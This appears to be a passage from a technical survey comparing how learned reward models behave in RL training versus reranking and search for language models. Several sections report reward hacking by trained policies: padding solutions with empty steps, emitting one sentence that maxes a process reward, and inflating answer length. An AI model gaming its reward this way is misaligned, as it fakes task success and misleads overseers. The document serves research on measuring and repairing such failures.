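These were small models from 2023 and early 2024, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether larger scorers or more training data would remove the problem. Newer results from Gan and colleagues suggest that a better scorer at least postpones it. When they kept four prefixes and increased the number of continuations for each from 4 to 12, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 62.3% to 61.4% with the step-trained scorer but rose from 76.0% to 79.8% with their best scorer.

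### Failure with an exact value function

Beam search can fail even when every value is exactly right, so better scorers can't solve everything. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove this with a small example in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. Suppose an answer is a string of 20 bits and the policy picks every bit at random.

- If the first bit is 1, the reward is 1/512, whatever follows.
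- If the first bit is 0 and the last ten bits are all 0, the reward is 1.
- Any other answer earns nothing.

If the first bit is 0, the policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of filling the last ten places with zeros, so the value is 1/1,024. If the first bit is 1, the value is 1/512. Beam search compares these values correctly and prefers prefixes that start with 1. By the tenth bit there are 512 such prefixes, enough to fill any beam of width 512 or less, so no prefix that starts with 0 remains. The search ends with a reward of 1/512 when it could have had 1.

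The value function gives the average result if the policy completes the answer without further search, but here the search would have continued. If it had kept a prefix that started with 0, the value function would have guided it to a zero at each of the last ten places. So an exact value function can underrate a risky start that further search would have turned into a good answer.

Scoring each prefix by its best possible completion (the last row of the earlier table) avoids the problem. With that score, a beam of width one finds the best answer. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a reward model to approximate it by requiring each prefix's score to match the highest score among its one-token extensions. The drawback is that this score is harder to estimate from samples than an average, because the samples may never include the best completion.

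Sampling does better than beam search here, too. If a system picks each answer with probability proportional to its reward times its probability under the policy, a third of its answers earn the full reward. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that beam search does better in other cases.

### Backtracking

Sampling also has a weakness, because small errors in the scores add up. Suppose valid answers use only the letters a and b, in equal proportions on average, and the scorer overrates every prefix that ends in a by 10%. A system that samples each letter according to the scores then writes a 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters, the excess of a's is about half a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. Over 10,000 letters, it is almost five standard deviations, so nearly every output has more a's than a correct sampler would be likely to produce.

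Rohatgi and colleagues fix this by letting the system delete what it has written. Their algorithm, VGB, treats all possible prefixes as a tree and wanders through it. At each move it stays put with probability one half. Otherwise, it either adds a token or removes the last one, with chances proportional to these weights:

- adding a token: its probability under the policy × the score of the longer prefix
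- removing the last token: the score of the current prefix

The errors cancel because the same score affects both entering a prefix and leaving it. An overrated prefix gets more visits, but its inflated score also makes the system more likely to back out. Over time, the frequency of each complete answer depends only on its probability under the policy and its own final reward.

The guarantee requires the scores on prefixes to be within a constant factor of the true values, and the final reward to be exact. The permitted error doesn't have to shrink as answers get longer. For an answer of H steps, on the order of H² moves are enough to bring the distribution of finished answers as close as desired to the target. A run often stops on an unfinished prefix, so the system may have to repeat it about H times, for a total on the order of H³ moves. A refinement reduces the total to the order of H².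 Ignoring constants, that is a million moves for an answer of 1,000 tokens if each token is a step, or 400 if the answer is divided into 20 larger steps.

If the final reward is a learned proxy, VGB samples faithfully according to the proxy's scores. It can correct for errors in scoring a prefix, but not for a proxy that overrates a finished answer. When Rohatgi and colleagues require only that scores be accurate on average, rather than that the final reward be exact, they prove a weaker guarantee that the system will not make most good answers drastically rarer than they should be.

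The experiments on VGB are small. In one, a 0.5B model had to write English without the letter "e". Ordinary constrained sampling blocks each forbidden token as it comes up, which can leave the model stuck in an awkward sentence. VGB could go back and choose different tokens, and GPT-4o-mini rated its text more coherent. The benefits mostly required extra computation, and none of the tests involved difficult reasoning.

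### Machine translation and AlphaZero

The limits of search appeared in machine translation before reward models became common. Developers train a translation model to assign high probability to human translations, then use beam search to look for the translation with the highest probability, so the search maximizes the same quantity used in training.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed how to find the translation to which a model assigns the highest probability. Every added word lowers a translation's probability, so an exact search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They tested this search by translating 2,169 sentences from English into German and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

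| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This can happen because a translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a model assigns 80% probability to each word in a good 30-word translation, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.1%, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.2% ranks higher. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the empty translation was almost always the most probable.

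Beam search worked because it usually missed the model's highest-scoring output. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows the same pattern with ordinary beams. Quality peaked at a width of 10, and wider beams produced translations that were too short. Dividing the score by length corrected the length, but exact search still did slightly worse than plain beam search (36.4 against 37.0) on the sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could compare the two. Training had produced a model that translated well with a light search, even though its highest-scoring output was often useless.

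By contrast, AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, generally gets stronger with more search. It uses tree search with a learned value function. Liu and colleagues describe tree search as indispensable to the superhuman play of the earlier AlphaGo programs.

AlphaZero also searches during training, when it plays games against itself and runs a tree search before every move. Its policy network learns to imitate the moves that the search visited most, and its value network learns to predict who won. If the value network overrates a type of position, the search steers games toward it, the program loses more of them than predicted, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. Both sides keep searching throughout these games, so unlike the value function in the 20-bit example, the value network doesn't assume play without search. The rules of the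 game determine who won, so the final reward has no errors to exploit.

In language model search, the reward model usually stays fixed, while the search selects for outputs that the reward model scores too highly. The value function usually estimates how well the policy would do without search. Liu and colleagues suggest using tree search to train language models, but they expect that building the tree will be slower than sampling answers and that, with so many possible tokens at each step, visit counts may be too low to learn much from.

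## The same reward models tested in training and in selection

A few studies have used the same reward models, or rewards learned in the same way, both in training and to select outputs at inference. Success in one use was often a poor predictor of success in the other.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for reward models and tested how well scores on it predicted the models' results in training and in selection. On most of the benchmark's prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would earn 25%.

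The selection test used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of their picks. The test deliberately used a weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many right that choosing among them mattered less.

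The training experiment used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so their numbers aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy and its training prompts | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Two that learned only from other prompts | 66–67 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
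| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Three deliberately bad ones | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

Among the nine matching reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to training. The policy trained with the lowest-scoring model reached 60.2, and the one trained with the highest-scoring model reached 59.8. But the lowest-scoring model was clearly the worst of the nine at picking answers.

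The three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at picking answers, but training with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Training with one of the deliberately bad reward models worked just as well as training with the best of these three.

Without the deliberately bad reward models, the correlation between the two results is about −0.5. It is negative because of the three Llama-based models; among the other 11, it is about +0.4. Malik and colleagues found that three older benchmarks also predicted reranking well and training poorly.

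### Why the mismatch hurt training more

The Llama-based reward models and the policy are more closely related than the results might suggest. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model and differ only in later training. For technical reasons, Malik and colleagues ran PPO only with reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, so they did not try more distant model families.

They don't explain why reranking escaped the problem, but another of their results suggests a reason. When reward models ranked answers from eight language models, each group of reward models tended to rank answers from its own family higher than the other groups did. In reranking, all 16 candidates come from the same policy, so a bias toward Llama-like text affects them about equally and mostly cancels out. In training, the same bias could add up over many updates, because the policy can earn reward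 for becoming more Llama-like without giving better answers.

Low reward variance could also explain the gap, if the Llama-based models gave similar scores to all of Tulu's outputs, but Malik and colleagues didn't measure the variance. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with a KL penalty about a third smaller, so the penalty probably wasn't simply outweighing the reward.

Reranking offered less protection when the reward model had been trained on mismatched prompts. The two such models picked worse answers than eight of the nine trained on matching prompts, despite their high benchmark scores. They were also trained on only 80,000 comparisons, while most of the others had at least 270,000, so the prompts may not fully explain the difference.

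One part of the benchmark tests for an error that matters mainly in training. Some questions have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reranker that always ranks "red" above "green" does no harm, but training on that preference could produce a policy that almost always answers "red". The benchmark therefore checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among right answers.

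### When useful selectors damage training

By 2024, researchers had shown that outcome and process reward models could improve mathematical answers through reranking and search. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models also helped in training. They did not test reranking themselves, so the contrast between training and selection relies on the earlier work.

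Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was trained with PPO on mathematics problems with known answers. One run rewarded only correct final answers, and the others added a learned reward.

| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + process reward model | 11.2% after one epoch |
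| Correct answer + repaired process reward | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model made no difference in training, probably because it only predicts what the answer key already shows. The same prediction is valuable in selection, where there is usually no answer key.

Training with the process reward model damaged the policy, which learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the sensible opening steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while a later step that read "Step nothing." scored 0.13. That score was suitably low, but the training reward was the sum of all the step scores, so even a poor step added a little. The whole solution received a reward of 146.4, although a correct answer was worth only 5.

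A reranker that judged solutions by their lowest or last step score would have ranked this solution near the bottom. The reward model's scores were usable for selection, but summing them made them exploitable in training. Repeating a correct step also raised the total, but a correct solution with a repeated step is still correct if a reranker picks it.

Reranking is also less likely to sample such outputs. If the starting policy writes a long string of empty steps once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-16 would produce one on about one prompt in 6,000. Gao, Xu and colleagues sampled 8,192 solutions per training batch, so a run like theirs would produce one about every 12 batches, and training would make each one more likely in later batches.

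### Limiting the total reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues repaired the reward with two changes that stop extra steps from paying. The first, Clip, replaces a step's score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing, and "Step nothing." costs the policy 0.77. Adding steps can then never raise the total.

The second change, Delta, pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. In a solution of K steps with scores r₁, r₂ and so on, step k earns

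r_k − r_(k+1)

The exceptions are the second-to-last step, which earns its full score, and the last, which earns only the reward for a correct answer. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they earn 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. These rewards total 0.9 from the first step onward and 0.8 from the second. The total from any step before the last is that step's own score, however many steps follow. The policy still gets credit for a good step, but it can't earn more by padding the rest of the solution.

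Simpler fixes were less reliable. Dividing the total by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, could still give a repetitive solution a higher reward than the correct one. Standardizing the scores gave 29.7% after two epochs but 12.4% after five.

Training with Clip and Delta together beat training with the plain correctness reward on MATH for five of six policies, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The two fixes therefore keep training from failing badly, but the process reward model adds little to the correctness reward.

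The repaired reward would make a poor reranker. Without the answer key, the total that Delta gives a solution depends only on its first step, so a mistake in any later step would not change the total.

### Process rewards without an answer key

Limiting the total isn't enough when the process reward model supplies the entire reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME. The reward was the last step's score with one process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, and the lowest step score with the other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so neither reward could grow by summing step scores.

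The paper's abstract combines two different failures when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped solving problems and always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error, so its lowest step score is very high.

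Accuracy was low partly because AIME problems are hard for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Correct solutions were rare from the start, so even a good reward would have had little to reinforce. The rise in reward is more informative, because it was large even though the policy barely improved.

In the Skywork run, part of the rise in reward came from style. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the starting policy's solutions averaged a reward of 0.246 and the trained policy's averaged 0.641. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, a loss of 43% of the gain.

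An ordinary robustness test would probably have missed this. Tiwari and colleagues also rephrased existing solutions that no policy had optimized, and the scores from a larger Skywork model fell by only 0.02 on average. A developer who ran that check would have concluded that wording hardly mattered. Reranking an untrained policy's outputs is much closer to that check than to the training run. Even the sentence that ruined training with the Qwen model would do little harm in reranking, because a policy attempting a problem rarely stops after announcing that it will solve it.

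DeepSeek ran into similar problems early in developing its R1 reasoning model and gave up on process reward models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes DeepSeek's reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs its own retraining pipeline.

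The difficulties of defining and judging steps would also affect a reranker, but reward hacking at this scale, and the retraining it requires, come from optimizing a policy against the scores. DeepSeek did keep a form of selection, using rejection sampling to collect fine-tuning data between two rounds of reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Some rewards developed for training also prove useful for selection. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour. The common adversarial version alternates between training a scorer to tell these examples from the policy's outputs and training the policy to raise the scores its outputs receive.

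Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions and a broad science benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Humans wrote the demonstrations for GSM8K, and language models wrote the rest. The learned reward model scored either the last token of a solution (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense). Three policies, three tasks and three versions of the reward model made 27 settings. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat picking one at random in 26 of them, although every policy had already trained on the same reward.

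Reranking produced its largest gain with the reward that had done worst in training. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the dense reward reached 38.4% accuracy, against 70.1% for a policy that only imitated the demonstrations. Reranking with the same reward added 17.4 points, bringing accuracy to 55.7%. However, a bad policy has more room to improve, and the result was still far below imitation alone.

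Fanconi and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using every version of the reward to choose among the imitation policy's outputs. Two cases show how differently a reward can perform in training and in selection.

| Policy and task | Reward | Accuracy after training on it | Gain from reranking the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Sparse | 85.8% | +11.3 |
| | Interval | 78.8% | +8.3 |
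| | Dense | 38.4% | +11.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | Sparse | 43.3% | −0.2 |
| | Interval | 36.6% | +4.4 |
| | Dense | 37.9% | +3.2 |

Fanconi and colleagues compared how well rewards worked in training and in reranking for six pairs of policy and task. The best reward for training was also the best for reranking in three pairs, compared with two expected by chance. On GSM8K, the sparse and dense rewards were about equally good for selecting answers, but training with one produced a policy more than twice as accurate as training with the other. On MMLU-Pro, the reward that produced the best Llama policy was the only one that didn't help with selection.

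Dense rewards may train badly because scoring every token amplifies the reward model's mistakes and makes the reward noisy. In reranking, the system averages the token scores and uses them once on a fixed set of answers, so the noise cannot change the policy.

Selecting answers with a learned reward can beat a random pick and still do worse than majority voting, which needs no reward model. With 16 answers from the imitation policy, majority voting did better than the learned reward in 13 of 18 settings. Weighting each vote by its reward usually did best.

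### Telling sources apart and telling quality apart

A scorer can learn to recognise who wrote an answer without learning whether the answer is good. Fanconi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. When the scorer treated every demonstration as good and every policy output as bad, the trained policy scored 31% and reranking added 4 points. They then also counted policy outputs as good if their answer matched the demonstration's. Both the good and bad examples now included text in the policy's style, so the scorer could no longer separate them by style alone. The trained policy's score rose to 56%, and reranking added 8 points.

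Next they added bad examples, made by corrupting demonstrations with wrong numbers or flipped arithmetic signs. These teach the scorer to notice a specific error in otherwise expert-looking text. As they added more kinds of corruption, the gain from reranking grew from 8 to 18 points, while accuracy after training stayed between 56% and 58%. A developer who looked only at training results would have seen little benefit from the corruptions.

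*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports a similar gap between how well a scorer separates sources and how well it picks answers. Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote all the demonstrations, with separate versions for adults and children. The scorer uses only eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness.

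The scorer distinguished GPT-5.1's answers quite well from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. On held-out examples, a random GPT-5.1 answer outscored a random GPT-OSS-20B answer 83% of the time for the adult version and 91% for the child version. But when the scorer was used to choose the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, a language-model judge preferred the chosen answer to another random candidate in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. For the adult version, the figure was 54.1%, which is within the range of chance.

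Wiliński and colleagues point out that all 16 candidates come from the same model and answer the same prompt. A feature can separate GPT-5.1's outputs from GPT-OSS-20B's almost perfectly and still be nearly constant among these candidates. They also found that the candidates were fairly similar, which leaves less to gain from selecting among them.

The same kind of scorer was much more effective in training, as long as it kept learning. Training started from a Qwen2.5-3B policy that had already imitated the demonstrations and that the judge preferred to the original Qwen model 79.0% of the time. Further training against a fixed scorer lowered that figure to 58.1%. The scorer had learned that demonstrations tend to be longer, and the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the scorer almost always rated the policy's answers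 as more demonstration-like than the demonstrations.

Repeatedly refitting the scorer to the policy's latest outputs kept answers near 650 tokens and raised the preference rate to 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, even with a fixed scorer (83.7%). The bias toward length was therefore serious only when a policy could keep exploiting it, since reranking can at most pick the longest of 16 existing answers.

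Training and reranking therefore expose different errors in a reward model. During training, a policy can learn to raise its score by changing how it writes, even if it almost never wrote that way at the start. Reranking suffers most when the reward model can't rank several ordinary answers to the same question. A reward model can do well in either use and fail in the other, so a developer who wants to use it for both has to test it in both.

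Testing a reward model by reranking takes much less compute than testing it in training. Malik and colleagues could generate 16 answers per prompt once and reuse them for all 113 reward models, while each of the 17 training tests needed its own PPO runs. Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark score or reranking results may therefore not discover its weaknesses as a training reward until they have trained a policy on it.

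## Reranking a model with the reward that trained it

A developer who has trained a policy against a reward model can use the same reward model to rerank the policy's outputs, with no new labels or further training. But training has already moved the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly, so reranking by the same scores may gain little, or may further exploit the reward model's errors.

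*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a web-browsing model from OpenAI that used one reward model for both reranking and PPO training. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations of browsing and answering, then fitted the reward model to about 16,000 human comparisons of answers. Judges preferred the imitation model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. Training the imitation model with PPO instead gave answers that judges preferred 58% of the time. If the two gains had added up on the Bradley-Terry scale, the combination would have won about 75% of comparisons. But PPO added little to best-of-64, and the researchers left it out of the models they evaluated in full.

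They suggest two reasons. The first is that both methods optimize the same reward model, which PPO in particular can easily overoptimize. That reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-N policies, so its training data included few answers like PPO's. The second is that reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, so 64 samples from the trained policy contain fewer distinct answers to choose from.

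### How training and selection add up

An idealized case shows what to expect from reusing a reward model. If training with a KL penalty fully converges, it gives each output y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/b)

where b is the penalty setting, called λ earlier. Suppose the system then selects softly from a very large pool of the trained policy's outputs, picking each with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/c). With a small c, it almost always picks one of the top scorers. The outputs it returns have probabilities proportional to

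π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/b) · exp(r(y)/c) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) · (1/b + 1/c))

Training alone with a weaker penalty of 1/(1/b + 1/c) would have given the same result. If b and c are both 0.2, this penalty is 0.1, so reranking has the same effect as halving b. If a developer chose b to keep quality from falling, reranking partly undoes that choice.

The extra pressure may still be worthwhile. In this ideal case, training changes an output's probability only according to its score. Outputs that score 3, for example, become more common, but the mix of good and bad ones among them stays the same. Reranking therefore continues along the same curve of average true reward against proxy reward, starting from a higher score.

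That curve is a straight line when the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed. If their variances are 1 and 0.25, training with b = 1 raises the average true reward by 1 and the average error by 0.25, and changes neither variance. Best-of-64 then adds about 2.1 to the true reward, the same as it would have added before training. Reusing the reward model does not reduce the gain from reranking here, so WebGPT's missing gain must have some other cause.

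The curve may bend downward at high scores. For normally distributed scores, d, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across training and reranking. On the illustrative curve used earlier, R = d(1 − 0.25d), training to d = 1.5 gives a gain of 0.94. Equally strong selection then raises d to 3 and lowers the total gain to 0.75. This corresponds to OpenAI's first explanation, that training has already captured most of the improvement the reward model can provide.

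### When training leaves less to choose from

Lost diversity can remove most of the gain from reranking even if the reward model's errors get no larger. Suppose again that the true reward has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25. Training might reduce the variance of the true reward to 0.1 and leave the error variance unchanged if the policy stops making the mistakes that the reward model can recognize, but its answers still vary in features, such as length or tone, that affect the score without affecting the true reward.

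| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true reward | 1 | 0.1 |
| Variance of the error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of a proxy gain that is real | 80% | 29% |
| Gain in proxy reward, N = 64 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Gain in true reward, N = 64 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Gain in true reward with a perfect scorer, N = 64 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Reranking lost about four-fifths of its benefit, but a developer who looked only at the proxy reward would think it had lost about half. Most of the loss would have occurred even with a perfect scorer, because the trained policy's answers are too alike in quality. That similarity isn't necessarily bad, since a policy that always wrote the best possible answer would gain nothing from reranking.

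*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports a loss of this kind in programming, where best-of-N gave worse results at large N after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The paper addresses this by training the policy to maximize the reward of the best of several samples. Verifiable rewards in programming usually come from tests, so lost diversity is a more likely cause than errors shared between training and selection.

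### Systems that used one reward model for both

WebGPT's result is about whether training still helps a system that already reranks, not whether reranking still helps a trained policy. In two sets of experiments, DeepMind found different answers to these two questions.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers questions and supports its claims with quotes from web pages. The researchers trained GopherCite against a reward model and used the same reward model to rerank its answers. Human raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it.

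In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and learned to imitate the one that an outcome reward model scored highest. At test time it again wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the system returned the final answer whose solutions had the highest total score.

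| Percentage of good answers | Neither | Training only | Reranking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite, short factual questions | 50.4 | 60.9 | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| GopherCite, requests for explanations | 36.4 | 46.3 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| GSM8K, policy fine-tuned on human solutions | 58.9 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 87.3 |
| GSM8K, policy prompted with five examples | 45.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 86.2 |

Reranking improved all four trained policies by 14 to 21 percentage points. Adding training to a system that already reranked had a much less consistent effect, from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 14.

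GopherCite's results come from small samples. The loss on factual questions is 6 questions out of 115, and the gain on explanations is 11 out of 121. Menick and colleagues also chose the pool sizes after seeing which worked best, using 16 candidates for the trained policy on explanations and 64 elsewhere. When raters instead compared the explanations with human-written ones, training made almost no difference, with the reranked answers preferred 42.9% of the time with training and 41.7% without it.

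Menick and colleagues suggest that the loss on factual questions came from reduced diversity or from the larger share of explanation questions in training. Raters also found the trained policy's explanations less plausible as the number of candidates grew, which hints at overoptimization.

The GSM8K results are easier to explain, because some overlap between the gains from training and reranking is expected even if the reward model has no errors. If the policy had learned to imitate the chosen solutions perfectly, each output would already be the best of 96, and choosing the best of 96 such outputs would amount to best-of-9,216. For normally distributed scores, the first selection raises the average score by about 2.5 standard deviations, and the second adds only about 1.3.

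For the policy fine-tuned on human solutions, training raised reranking accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, or 28 of the 1,319 test problems. When a process reward model was used for both training and reranking, the gain was 1.2 points. The true gains may be smaller because Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of training and kept the round with the lowest test-set error.

The five-example policy gained much more from training than the fine-tuned policy did. It started out weaker, and the researchers also retrained its reward model after every round. Retraining the reward model made no significant difference in preliminary runs with the fine-tuned policy, so the weaker start may explain most of the extra gain.

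The chatbot Sparrow, also from DeepMind, had two reward models. One predicted which reply people would prefer, and the other predicted whether a reply broke a rule. DeepMind used both in training and again to rank eight candidate replies. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) calls reinforcement learning and reranking "complementary". People preferred the replies more often when they were reranked, with every kind of policy tested, trained or not. Reinforcement learning with reranking gave the best combination of preferred replies and resistance to users who tried to make the chatbot break its rules.

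Part of Sparrow's gain came from choosing whether to show evidence, since four of the eight candidates used web search results and four didn't. Picking from only eight candidates also puts little optimization pressure on the reward models. The best-of-N formula gives a KL divergence of 1.2 nats.

### When the reward also measures the result

Developers can check the reward model against human ratings or answer keys. Without such a check, they can easily mistake a higher score for better quality.

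In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) trained translation models with PPO on COMET-QE, a learned metric that predicts human ratings of a translation without using a reference translation. They then used COMET-QE to pick the best of 100 candidates. For a trained English-to-French model, this raised the COMET-QE score from 17.7 to 36.1, but BLEURT, another learned metric, fell from 68.1 to 67.6, and BLEU from 36.3 to 32.6.

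Reranking harmed the untrained French model more than the trained one. It lowered the untrained model's BLEURT from 68.1 to 66.2 and its BLEU from 35.6 to 30.0.

| Test set | COMET-QE, reranking only | COMET-QE, both | BLEURT, reranking only | BLEURT, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, WMT16 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| French, WMT15 | 39.1 | 36.1 | 66.2 | 67.6 |
| German, IWSLT2017 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
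| French, IWSLT2017 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 |

On all four test sets, reranking chose translations that scored lower on COMET-QE when the policy had already trained on that metric. In the idealized theory they should have scored higher, because the effects of training and reranking add up. The trained policies' candidates probably varied too little to reach the highest scores. The lack of variety also limited how far reranking could exploit the metric, and BLEU was higher with training on every test set.

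In *CellFluxRL*, Wu, Su and colleagues at Stanford (2026) report much larger combined gains for a model that predicts how cells will look under a microscope after drug treatment. They trained it on a weighted total of seven rewards, which check, for example, whether each nucleus lies inside its cell and whether a classifier can recognize the drug's effect. Training raised the total from −2.44 to 0.46, and choosing the best of four images with the same rewards raised it to 3.15. The trained model also beat the untrained one at every number of candidate images tested.

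All of these gains are in the rewards that training and selection optimized. Selection hardly changed two separate measures of how closely the images resemble real ones. FID improved from 24.01 to 23.19 and KID worsened from 0.014 to 0.016 (lower is better for both).

The definitions of four of the rewards also suggest that selection went too far. Each reward is the negative squared distance between a measurement, such as nucleus size or the number of cells, and its average for real images, divided by the variance among real images. Real images therefore average −1. The trained model averaged between −1.04 and −0.53, and selection raised the averages to between −0.41 and −0.28. The selected images are closer to the average than real images are. Much of the gain in reward therefore makes the images more uniform without making them more realistic.

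### Reranking with a different reward model

An obvious remedy is to train with one reward model and rerank with another. How much this helps depends on why reusing the first one fails.

Suppose training has pushed every output to the same score, so the first reward model can't distinguish them. With the original variances of 1 and 0.25, the true reward of those outputs still has a variance of 0.2. A second reward model with independent errors of the same size would gain about 0.7 in true reward at N = 64. But in the shrinking-variance example, where training reduced the variance of the true reward to 0.1, the second reward model would gain 0.4, no more than the first. Using a different reward model can avoid repeating the first one's errors, but the gain is still limited by how much the outputs differ in true reward.

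Ramos and colleagues tried a version of this remedy. They trained one policy on COMET-QE and another on COMET, a metric that compares a translation with a reference. They then reranked each policy's candidates with COMET, using the policy's other candidates as references. After reranking, the policy trained on COMET-QE had the higher BLEURT score on all four test sets, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. About half of that lead existed before reranking, so COMET-QE may have been the better training reward. The two metrics are also closely related and probably share errors.

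On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues got higher accuracy when they used the outcome reward model for both training and reranking than when they trained on correct final answers and used the reward model only for reranking. Accuracy was 87.3% compared with 85.8% for the fine-tuned policy, and 86.2% compared with 83.4% for the five-example policy.

They suggest that the outcome reward model had learned to check the reasoning. In 85% of cases, its predictions matched human labels of whether the steps so far were correct, but they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on in only 77%. As a training reward, it could therefore favor sound solutions over ones that reached the right answer by luck. Replacing a good training reward just so that training and reranking use different models can hurt performance more than the separation helps.

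A reward model trained on held-out data may also share the first one's errors. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate comparisons to estimate quality without asking people each time. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-N answers from the imitation model, but they found it less reliable for answers from a policy optimized against a reward model with reinforcement learning. Both reward models had learned from the same kind of data, which included few answers from such policies, so they may well have overrated the same unusual answers. A second reward model is more likely to help if it has been trained on the optimized policy's own outputs.

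### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also collect new preferences on the trained policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Menick and colleagues did this with GopherCite, collecting new ratings of answers from their best current models in each round. This may partly explain why reranking still helped the trained policy so much.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how much refreshing the reward model reduces overoptimization. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. They trained a new proxy reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it with PPO. The proxies had 70 million or 160 million parameters, so they were much weaker than the gold model.

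In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL when each round restarted from the original policy, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

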